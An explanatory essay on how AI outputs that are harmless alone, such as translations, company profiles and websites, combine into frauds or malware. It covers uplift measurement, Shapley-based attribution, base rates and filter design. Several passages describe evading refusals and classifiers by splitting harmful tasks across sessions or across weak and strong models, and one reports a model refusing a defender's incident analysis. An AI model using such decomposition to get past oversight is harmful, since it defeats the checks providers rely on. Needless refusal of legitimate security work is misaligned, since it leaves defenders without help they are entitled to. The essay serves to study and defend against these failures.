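# Judging AI outputs that are harmless alone but dangerous once combined

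## What it means for a harmless output to become part of a harm

The companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude (their providers) refuse some requests because the answer would help someone do harm. But many harmful projects involve a lot of ordinary work. A fraud needs letters and web pages, and a computer break-in needs scripts, some of which a system administrator might routinely write. A person can get this work from an AI system piece by piece, then combine the pieces elsewhere with things the system never supplied to make something the provider would have refused to make.

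Suppose a fraud ring wants people to invest in a firm that does not exist. One member asks a chatbot to translate a short, polite message inviting the reader to a group chat about investing. Another asks for a profile of a small trading company and its staff. A third asks for a website with a home page and a contact form. The ring already has a stolen list of phone numbers and a fake trading platform, which shows victims invented profits while the ring keeps their deposits. It sends the message to the numbers on the list. Anyone who gets suspicious and looks up the firm finds a respectable-looking website.

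A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would find no statement they could identify as false and no rule to apply. The translation is accurate, and the website is ordinary. The profile describes a company that does not exist, but nothing in the text shows this, and people want the same kind of text for firms they are about to register, for classroom exercises and for novels.

The ring is fictional but closely resembles real ones. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to translate and to write website content and biographies of fake employees. The networks steered victims into sending money to fake trading platforms.

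### Terms

A *component* is an output that is harmless or ordinary alone but can form part of a harmful whole, like the translation, the profile and the website. A *complement* is anything else the user needs to complete the harm. Here the complements are the stolen phone numbers and the fake platform. In other cases they may be skill, money, other software or the output of a different company's model.

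*Assembly* is the step in which the user combines components and complements. It usually happens on the user's own devices, where the provider cannot see it and has to infer it. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a Russian-speaking malware developer obtained "building-block code" from ChatGPT and then "likely assembled" it into something malicious. OpenAI could not verify what the developer did off its platform.

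The *composition problem* is that components can each be judged acceptable and still be unacceptable in combination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, includes in its threat model a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. The problem also extends across companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed in experiments that people can misuse several models together even when each one is safe by itself.

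*Dual use* means having both legitimate and harmful applications, and the term comes up most often in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) claims more broadly that the AI capability behind a risk is value neutral and becomes risky only through what a person intends and does. That is plausible for a capability such as translation or image generation, but less plausible as a claim about all outputs, because producing a forged passport is bad whatever the user says about it.

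*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the AI output than with the best alternative available. The ring needed some translation to carry out the fraud in that language, but free translation software has existed for years, so the uplift from its translated message may be close to nothing. An output can therefore be part of a real crime and still add little. OpenAI reported that its models gave the malware developer no capability that wasn't also available from several public sources.

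Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, which matters when comparing their findings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, uses the term only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic has used it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI, in a 2024 document, used it for the difference between one model version and the next. OpenAI's usage has since moved closer to the others, with its card for Astra referring to "counterfactual uplift" to people pursuing a biological or chemical weapon.

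Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and a comparison group does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's framework that adopts this method and sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. The framework never specifies how much uplift is material, and the assessment gave it 25% for how well it quantified its thresholds. A related term, *marginal risk*, covers the effect of a whole product. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

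### Four places where harm can lie

An output can be harmful in itself. Anyone who knows that a legal notice is forged can object to it without knowing what else the user plans to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network whose members generated images of forged passports and legal notices, each of which a provider can object to on its own. They also generated a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, which is harder to judge on its own because designers often draw mock-ups of trading screens.

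A user's stated purpose can be reason to refuse a request for otherwise harmless text. If a member of a fraud ring asks a model to translate a message and mentions that it is for cheating pensioners out of their savings, the model should decline. The translation would be word for word the same without that remark, and the only difference is that the provider knows what it is for. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to hide their purpose, though some do not bother.

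Harm can come from combining several outputs. For example, a message, a profile and a website might together present a company to the public, and someone who saw all three might ask why a firm with no apparent history needed to approach strangers. The AI provider has the relevant evidence, at least in principle, because its own system produced every piece, but it may be unable to tell that the requests belong together.

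The harm can also come from combining the output with things the AI system never supplied. The ring needs the stolen numbers and the fake platform, as well as the brochure, to commit the theft. An investigator who reread every conversation in the provider's records would find neither the numbers nor the platform.

The composition problem concerns the two kinds of combination, where the evidence of harm is scattered or missing. Harm in the text or in the stated purpose may also be hard to recognise, but the evidence for it is in a single exchange. OpenAI places "a meaningful share" of the threat activity it finds in what it calls a gray zone, where a request could indicate abuse or something innocent depending on its context. Its examples are translating texts, modifying code and creating a website, which are almost the same tasks the fictional ring requests.

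### How providers review use today

The large providers review use in stages. They train the model to decline harmful requests, then run classifiers on requests and answers, then investigate and ban accounts. The stages differ most in how much of the user's activity each one covers.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Claude is trained before release to decline requests for help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to generate malicious code or fraudulent content. A trained model responds to the conversation it is in, plus any context the provider adds. OpenAI tests Astra on long conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole exchange can, and it found large gains over earlier models. It also tests the model with a feature that combines safety signals from other conversations.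 If OpenAI has flagged an account as potentially high risk, the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). These measures don't help much when a user with no flags sends only one polite message to translate.

A *classifier* is a model that labels a request, an answer or a conversation as allowed or not while the main model is in use. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each for a specific kind of violation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.

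OpenAI monitors Astra in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it when the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's internal activations, the numerical patterns inside the network as it writes. If those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. These classifiers can use information that isn't visible in the conversation, but they can't detect what the user does next. The two-tier monitor also doesn't cover fraud, so a message about investing would ordinarily pass the first tier without further examination.

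Investigation comes after the user already has the answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation for review by trained staff, who consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, the company closes the account and may ban the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. To monitor potential cyber misuse and Claude's computer use, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which software condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks "violative only in aggregate".

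An investigator can also use evidence from outside the provider, and investigation is the only stage at which complements are likely to be discovered. OpenAI began its inquiry into the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. Unlike the chatbot's provider, a messaging company can notice that strangers are receiving the same invitation. But an investigator needs a way to link the requests. If the ring's members use unrelated accounts, or get the website from another company's model, the provider may have one translation and nothing to connect it to.

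Providers stack these stages on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the strategy defence-in-depth and defines it as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a solid part of one slice covers the hole in another. The layers may not be independent when an output is a harmless component of something dangerous. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together, which should help against a trick that works on only one of them. But a harmless translation involves no trick, so the model and the classifier both receive the same unobjectionable text and are both right to let it through.

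### Precision, recall and false positives

To measure how well any of these stages works, one needs to count both *false positives*, which are harmless cases that the system flags, and *false negatives*, which are harmful cases that it misses. The following invented counts describe a classifier that checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 belong to frauds.

| | Part of a fraud | Harmless | Total |
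|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The classifier in the table wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations, but 92% of its flags are wrong because fraud is rare. With 99,900 harmless conversations and only 100 harmful ones, a small error rate on the first group produces far more flags than a high success rate on the second. If the provider blocked every flagged conversation, it would turn away 920 innocent users to stop 80 fraudulent requests.

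Moving a given classifier's boundary generally reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a boundary so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions, including many almost certainly innocent ones, because the company considered missing a weapons request much worse than frustrating a student. A better classifier can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other as much. After retraining the classifier, the company diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model in its tests, and it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

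A provider cannot fill in the whole table. It learns about some false positives from complaints. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Precision can't be calculated from these figures, because the bans cover every sort of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and most banned users never appealed. Providers have even less information about the cases they miss, because a translation used in a fraud looks ordinary in their records unless a victim, a bank or another company connects it to the fraud. OpenAI evaluates Astra's misuse monitor on a test set of borderline conversations from real use, cases from its own investigators and synthetic examples. The recall measured on such a set depends on which harmful cases people already knew to include.

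## How components combine, and how much each one adds

Harmful projects, like ordinary ones, divide into parts because the parts have different requirements. Much harmful work requires skill only for the innocent parts. Building the fraud ring's website takes some skill, but nobody would object to it. The deception lies in filling in the name of a company that doesn't exist, which takes no skill.

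AI models also differ in capability and in willingness to help with harmful requests. The most capable ones generally refuse such requests. Many weaker ones are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them and run them privately, and users can often remove their refusals with a little retraining. A person can therefore give the hard but harmless part of a task to a strong model, which never receives a request it ought to refuse, and the easy but objectionable part to a weak one.

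Some tasks don't divide this way. The hard step may also be the dangerous one, in which case a provider can refuse it directly. Or assembly may be the hard part, so a beginner with every component still can't put them together.

### The first systematic test

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, measured how much a person gains from this division of labour. Other researchers had argued in 2023 that no system of refusals could guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless pieces. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested this idea on pairs of real models.

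In their threat model (the description of what the attacker can do), the attacker has a set of models and a goal, and any output either meets the goal or doesn't. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything obtained so far, picks a model, writes a request and reads the answer. The attacker wins by getting an output that meets the goal within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse test that developers run before a release.

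The attacker must also be unable to do the whole job unaided, or the models would add nothing. The authors argue that this condition holds when the attacker wants to automate the work or when the task is beyond human ability. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

The researchers tried two ways of dividing the work. In a *manual* division, a person decides in advance which part goes to which model. The strong model produces a complicated but innocent piece of work, and the weak model alters it. The researchers used this to produce sexually explicit images and code with a deliberate security flaw. In an *automated* division, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. The researchers used this for hacking scripts and for tweets meant to lower a particular person's opinion of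 a politician.

Dividing a task can help even when one model does all of it, so each experiment needed two comparisons, one with a single model attempting the whole task at once and one with a single model doing both halves. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the pairs. Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, DALL-E 3 is an OpenAI image generator, and the weak models are all open-weight.

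| Task | Weak model + strong model | Weak alone | Weak alone, work divided | Strong alone | Both together |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 + DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Explicit images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 + DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
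| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets aimed at one user | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets aimed at two users at once | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The strong and weak models failed for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus refused every direct request for flawed code, while most of the weak models answered and got it wrong. When the two were combined, the weak model only had to contribute a willingness to answer. Consistent with this, Llama 2 13B, a weak model that refused more than 80% of the time, never succeeded more than 4% of the time with any partner.

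For tweets aimed at one user, most of the gain came from dividing the work. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 47% to 68% when it split the task and did both halves itself, and adding Opus raised it by fewer than four more points. Opus added more when the tweets had to work on two users at once, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that combining models matters most for difficult tasks. They also found that success tended to rise with the quality of either model, and expected the problem to grow as models improved.

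The experiments have some weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus wrote the 100 programming problems and the 130 hacking tasks, so these may be less varied than real ones. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and also played the Twitter users, so we don't know how the tweets would have affected real people. The researchers argue that a poor judge should misjudge single models and combinations alike. The image results help address this concern because the researchers labelled those pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each one was made, and combinations still did much better than single models.

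The researchers queried the commercial models in April and May 2024, so the scores are out of date, but a later model shows the same pattern. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 gave correct answers to about 1% of a set of harmful biology questions when asked directly, and to between 45% and 51% when the questions were divided.

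People have also combined models outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a dating-app fraud that used models from several companies for separate jobs, and a research platform that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Models can also be combined less directly. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmless answers from a safeguarded model can serve as training data that makes another model more capable of harm.

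### Uplift as a difference between two chances

The table gives success rates, and uplift is a difference between two of them:

**uplift = chance of success with the output − chance of success with the best alternative**

In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded 43% of the time on flawed code. Llama alone succeeded 3% of the time, so Opus seems to have added about 40 percentage points. But an attacker free to choose among the weak models would have picked Mixtral 8x7B over Llama, because Mixtral succeeded 25% of the time alone. The best pair in the experiment reached 50%, so a strong model added at most about 24 points over the best alternative. Jones and colleagues say in a summary for lay readers that combinations sometimes did better by a factor of ten, but on this task the best pair did about twice as well as the best single model.

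The difference can disappear. In one pairing that Brown and colleagues tried, the attacker's own open-weight model was already so good that help from GPT-5 added nothing.

The formula also depends on what counts as success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model a procedure for making a virus. One group had the internet without AI. The other also had the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, so the uplift was −1.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

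Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so this measure could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. The uplift looks roughly zero if judged by finished viruses, and modest but probably real if judged by how far beginners get.

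The result changes again when the task moves from the bench to the computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code about biology, and the comparison group again had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because bench work also takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply and which isn't needed to answer questions on a screen.

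For reasons like these, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every study specify the people, task, setting and AI version to which its finding applies. It is also hard to judge a single component from the two biology trials, because both let people use a model as they liked and neither isolated the effect of one answer.

### When the user needs every component

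Suppose the fraud ring is trying to deceive a cautious investor with three components: the translated message, the company profile and the website. It has a 30% chance of getting the investor's money if it has all three, and no chance if any one is missing. Suppose also, for now, that the ring has no other way to get any of them. It can obtain the three in six orders, and the table shows how many percentage points each component adds to the chance in each order.

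| Order in which the ring obtains them | Message adds | Profile adds | Website adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Message, profile, website | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Message, website, profile | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Profile, message, website | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Profile, website, message | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Website, message, profile | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Website, profile, message | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The components add no uplift until the user has all of them, so whichever one comes last adds all 30 points. The website is identical in every row, but a researcher would measure its uplift as zero in people who had nothing else and as 30 points in people who already had the message and the profile. Both measurements would be correct, because an output's uplift depends on the situation, including what the user has already collected.

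If we drop the assumption that the ring has no other source and let it use free translation software, the message has an uplift of zero in every row, even when it comes last. The uplifts of the profile and the website then depend only on which of those two comes later.

### Dividing the responsibility

After a fraud, an investigator works backwards from the finished product. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened *but for* a given act. By that test, each of the three components accounts for all 30 points, because the fraud fails if any one is missing. The three contributions then add up to 90 points, though the fraud's total is only 30.

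The test goes wrong in the opposite direction when components are interchangeable. Suppose two AI companies each supply the ring with a suitable website. The ring could have committed the fraud with either site alone, so neither company's output was a but-for cause of it, even though the ring needed a website.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, are concerned with a deliberate version of this. *HANSARD* is a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Its authors use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading an act across interchangeable agents until no single one is necessary. They propose an index to expose it:

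**index = (V − sum of the individual effects) ÷ V**

V is how far the chance of harm falls if the investigator removes all the agents at once. An agent's individual effect is how far it falls if the investigator removes only that agent. For the two interchangeable websites, treated as agents, V is 30 and both individual effects are zero, so the index is (30 − 0) ÷ 30, or 1. This is its maximum, and it means the group mattered although no single member did. For the three necessary components, each individual effect is 30, so the index is (30 − 90) ÷ 30, or −2. An index of zero or below means that single members could have prevented the harm.

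The index distinguishes the two situations but doesn't divide the responsibility, and HANSARD warns against reading it as if it did. Computing it requires a recording of events that the investigator can replay with agents removed. A fraud ring that assembles its components on its own computers leaves the provider no such recording.

The standard way to divide a joint result is the *Shapley value*, from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation. It is the average in the last row of the table above. List every order in which the components could have arrived, note what each one adds on arrival, and take the mean. In symbols, for component i among N components:

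**φ(i) = (1 ÷ N!) × the sum, over all N! orders, of [v(P and i) − v(P)]**

Here P is the set of components that arrive before i in a given order, and v is the chance of success with a given set. The website arrives last in two of the six orders, so its value is (30 + 30) ÷ 6, or 10 points.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses the method to divide credit among cooperating language models, lists three properties that make it fair. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that changes nothing gets zero. All three hold in the ring's case, because the shares sum to 30, the components are equally necessary and get 10 each, and if free software could replace the translated message, its share would fall to zero and the other two would rise to 15. The method also handles interchangeable components, such as the two rival websites.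 Whichever arrives first adds 30 points and the other adds none, so each averages 15 and both companies share the blame.

Several recent papers apply the Shapley value to AI systems that act together. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its account of responsibility on it, and notes the further advantage that an agent's share never shrinks when its influence grows. *MACIE* (2025) uses it because judging agents one by one can be unfair when they interact strongly. An exact calculation has to cover every possible group of contributors, and N contributors form 2 to the power N groups, which is over a million for twenty. *MACIE* therefore estimates the value from a random sample of groups.

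The composition problem poses worse difficulties than computation. The analyst has to know the chance of success for every subset of components, including those the ring never tried, and decide what counts as one component. If the website has three pages and the ring needs them all, the analyst could count five components instead of three. Each would then get 6 points, and the website's share would rise from 10 to 18 without any change to the website. Whether the analyst counts the complements matters just as much. Adding the stolen phone numbers and the fake trading platform to the original three components reduces the AI system's share from the whole total to three fifths.

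Even a perfect calculation would only divide up causes. Most people would put nearly all the blame on the ring, whatever share the calculation gave it, because its members know they are stealing and the company whose model translated a polite message doesn't. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments, and they want investigators to report cause, responsibility and accountability separately. The Shapley value is useful more narrowly, for showing that "this component added nothing" and "this component added everything" can both be true of the same output, and for giving a defensible number in between.

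### The dispute over the baseline

In the uplift formula, the chance with the best alternative is the *baseline*, and AI companies disagree about what it should be. In its 2025 reporting on misuse, OpenAI looks for new abilities that public sources couldn't have provided. By that standard, the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) got about zero uplift.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It applies this definition to a series of computer break-ins, none of which, it says, relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, known software flaws and deceptive emails. But some breaches took only two to three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, because models did work that had previously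 required a team. Anthropic counts these cases as serious uplift, though they would score close to zero under OpenAI's approach.

Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. An intruder knows a published technique that works against one organisation in ten. Working by hand, the intruder can try it on five organisations in a week. With a model doing the routine work, the intruder can try fifty. The model doesn't improve the technique, so the chance of getting into any given organisation stays at 10% and the uplift per target is zero. But the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.5 to 5 a week, and the chance of at least one in a week rises from 41% to over 99%, an uplift of almost 59 percentage points.

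The malware developer may have been in a similar position. According to OpenAI, some of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, and the developer kept returning to the same code over many conversations. Public sources might have contained everything the developer needed but taken far longer to use. OpenAI found no new capability but gives no estimate of the time saved, so the uplift in speed is unknown.

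There is a good case for OpenAI's approach, because refusing help that is a short search away inconveniences honest users and hardly slows a criminal. The approach also suits harms where one success is a catastrophe, because the main worry there is that someone who could never have built a weapon becomes able to. The drawback of counting speed and scale is that almost any useful tool would qualify. Spreadsheets and email, for example, have surely made fraud faster. Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because the company chose the most notable cases it had found, and nobody observed what the same attackers would have done without AI.

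Still, testing whether a model gives people new abilities misses most of what matters for fraud and ordinary cybercrime. A fraud ring makes money by volume, and labour is a large part of its costs, so a model can help a ring that already knows how to cheat people by quickly translating its message into twenty languages. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scored models on how much help they gave over several exchanges, and even the most helpful rarely gave more than basic information available online. That is reassuring about what a fraudster can learn, but we can infer little from it about how much labour a model would save an experienced ring.

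Anthropic doesn't always give saved labour the same weight. In the biology part of the same report, it describes a researcher who used two of its weaker models to plan and analyse worrying experiments on bird flu. It judged the uplift limited because the help was "primarily clerical". Much of the work the models took over in the break-ins was also routine. The difference may be justified, since a thousand more attempts matter more in fraud than in virology, but if so, the right measure of uplift depends on the kind of harm.

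Another disagreement is whether the alternatives include other AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research institute GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into pre-AI ones, which leave out modern AI systems (for example by assuming only the technology of 2023), and post-AI ones, which include the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which kind they meant.

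The choice of baseline matters more with every release. Say that a beginner has a 2% chance of carrying out some harmful project without AI, and that each new model raises the chance by one percentage point over the previous model. A company that permits an increase of up to two points over existing models will approve ten releases in a row, even though together they raise the chance to 12%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back. GovAI points out that some companies' policies also let the company weaken its own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

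With a post-AI baseline, AI companies are in the same position as the two website suppliers. Suppose five companies' models can each build the ring's website equally well. Each company's uplift is zero when measured against the other four, and each can truthfully report that. But if all five refused, the ring would have to find a web designer.

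## Why reviewing one request at a time cannot settle the question

To refuse the fraud ring, each of the five companies would first have to recognise it. A company that receives the ring's translation request sees only a few lines of text, which an honest firm looking for investors abroad could also send. *Per-request review* means deciding whether to answer a request by looking only at that request and its answer, which leaves out most of the evidence against the ring.

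### The same text from two people

Suppose an honest user and a dishonest user send the same text. A rule that reads only the text will either serve both or refuse both. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help, because if it refuses 30% of the dishonest users who send a certain text, it will also refuse about 30% of the honest ones. Reading the model's answer doesn't help either, because the model wrote it from the same text, without any other information about the sender. A more intelligent reviewer would have the same problem, since the text doesn't contain the fact that separates the two users.

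Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument using the example of phishing in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). In phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as office emails do every day. The malicious content is in the file, which the model never receives, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to stop it from writing emails.

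*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the dilemma providers face when a question could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. Refusing such questions turns away legitimate users, but answering them helps some dangerous ones.

Refusing everyone is sometimes the right choice. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, reasoning that such images are harmful however they are used. A reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the subject consented, so their argument applies to these images too. They agreed, but still think it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nudes, because users lose much less than they would if it refused all requests for emails. They kept sexual images of children as an exception, since nobody has a legitimate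 use for them.

In computer security, refusing everyone can hinder defenders. According to *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from the security research group Cisco Talos, the AI company Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026 and asked its main cloud model to analyse the evidence. The model refused, which delayed the company's response.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that both users send exactly the same text. Researchers can construct such cases, as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) did by pairing each of its questions, such as how to light a fire without matches, with an innocent motive and a malicious one. Outside experiments, a scammer's investment pitch usually differs a little from an honest one, perhaps by promising more or pressing the reader to decide by Friday. The question is then how much such differences help a reviewer.

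### What one cue is worth

Suppose a provider receives a million requests to translate an investment pitch, and 1,000 of them come from scammers. Before the provider reads a request, the chance that it comes from a scammer is 0.1%. Suppose also that 40% of the scammers' pitches press the reader to decide quickly, compared with 2% of the honest ones. This pressure is twenty times as common in scammers' pitches, which makes it a good cue by most standards.

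It appears in 400 of the scammers' requests and 19,980 of the honest ones. A request that contains it therefore has a 400 in 20,380 chance of coming from a scammer, or about 2%. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

**odds after the cue = odds before the cue × how many times as common the cue is among scammers**

The odds that the sender is a scammer start at 1 to 999, and the cue raises them to 20 to 999. To make a scammer as likely as an honest sender, the cue would have to be 999 times as common among scammers as among honest senders. Even the invented classifier in the first section was only about 87 times as likely to flag a fraudulent conversation as a harmless one.

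Whether a 2% chance justifies a refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Refusing every request with the cue turns away about 50 honest firms for each scammer, so it makes sense only if serving a scammer does at least 50 times as much harm as turning away an honest firm. Refusing a translation that free software can provide prevents almost no harm. But an answer that might help someone start an epidemic could easily do more than 50 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, which is roughly why Anthropic first drew its boundary in biology so broadly.

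A provider could require several cues and flag a request only when all of them are present. The next table assumes that each cue appears in 40% of scammers' requests and 2% of honest ones, and that the cues are independent within each group, so the presence of one doesn't change the chance of another.

| Cues required | Scam requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
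| 1 | 400 | 19,980 | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 160 | 400 | 28.6% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 88.9% | 6.4% |

With three cues, nearly nine in ten flags are right, but the provider misses 936 of the 1,000 scammers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a general model of screening, where requiring more flags removes false alarms very quickly but eventually misses true cases. The table also overstates how much several cues in a single message reveal, because a writer who presses the reader to decide quickly probably makes large promises as well, so the second cue adds less information than the first.

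Real detectors have the same trouble with rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the researchers set the detector to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alarms for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, one alarm in 250 would be right.

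The type of harmless run mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. An honest investment pitch is this kind of lookalike. One detector based on word frequencies kept its precision above 50% at the 2% attack rate, so rare attacks don't make every method fail. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested four models that detect phishing websites and found that all of them did worse as the share of phishing sites fell from 5% towards 0.05%.

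The conclusion depends on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, uses 8% as a realistic share of malicious queries, and in its worked example 44% of flags are right. With a starting rate of 8%, the twentyfold cue about pressing the reader would be right 63% of the time instead of 2%. A single rate for all traffic would also mislead, because scammers may be common among people translating investment pitches and very rare among people asking for recipes.

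OpenAI was reportedly serving over two billion queries a day in 2025 (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). At that scale, a filter that wrongly flagged one query in a thousand would flag about two million harmless ones daily.

### Filtering as a security problem

So far the reviewer has been uncertain about the sender. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, show that a filter can fail even if it makes no mistakes about the text. They define a filter in terms of a set P, which contains every text the provider permits:

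**f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′**

Here x is a request or an answer, and x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. The provider can choose any P, and we can suppose the filter always correctly identifies whether a text belongs to P.

Suppose someone can build a forbidden text w from permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ. The paper writes this as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where S is the *structure*, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. The filter guarantees that each piece is in P. If the user requests the pieces in separate conversations, the filter receives neither the other pieces nor S, so it cannot check w. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, several robots each do something that appears innocent, and together they poison a person.

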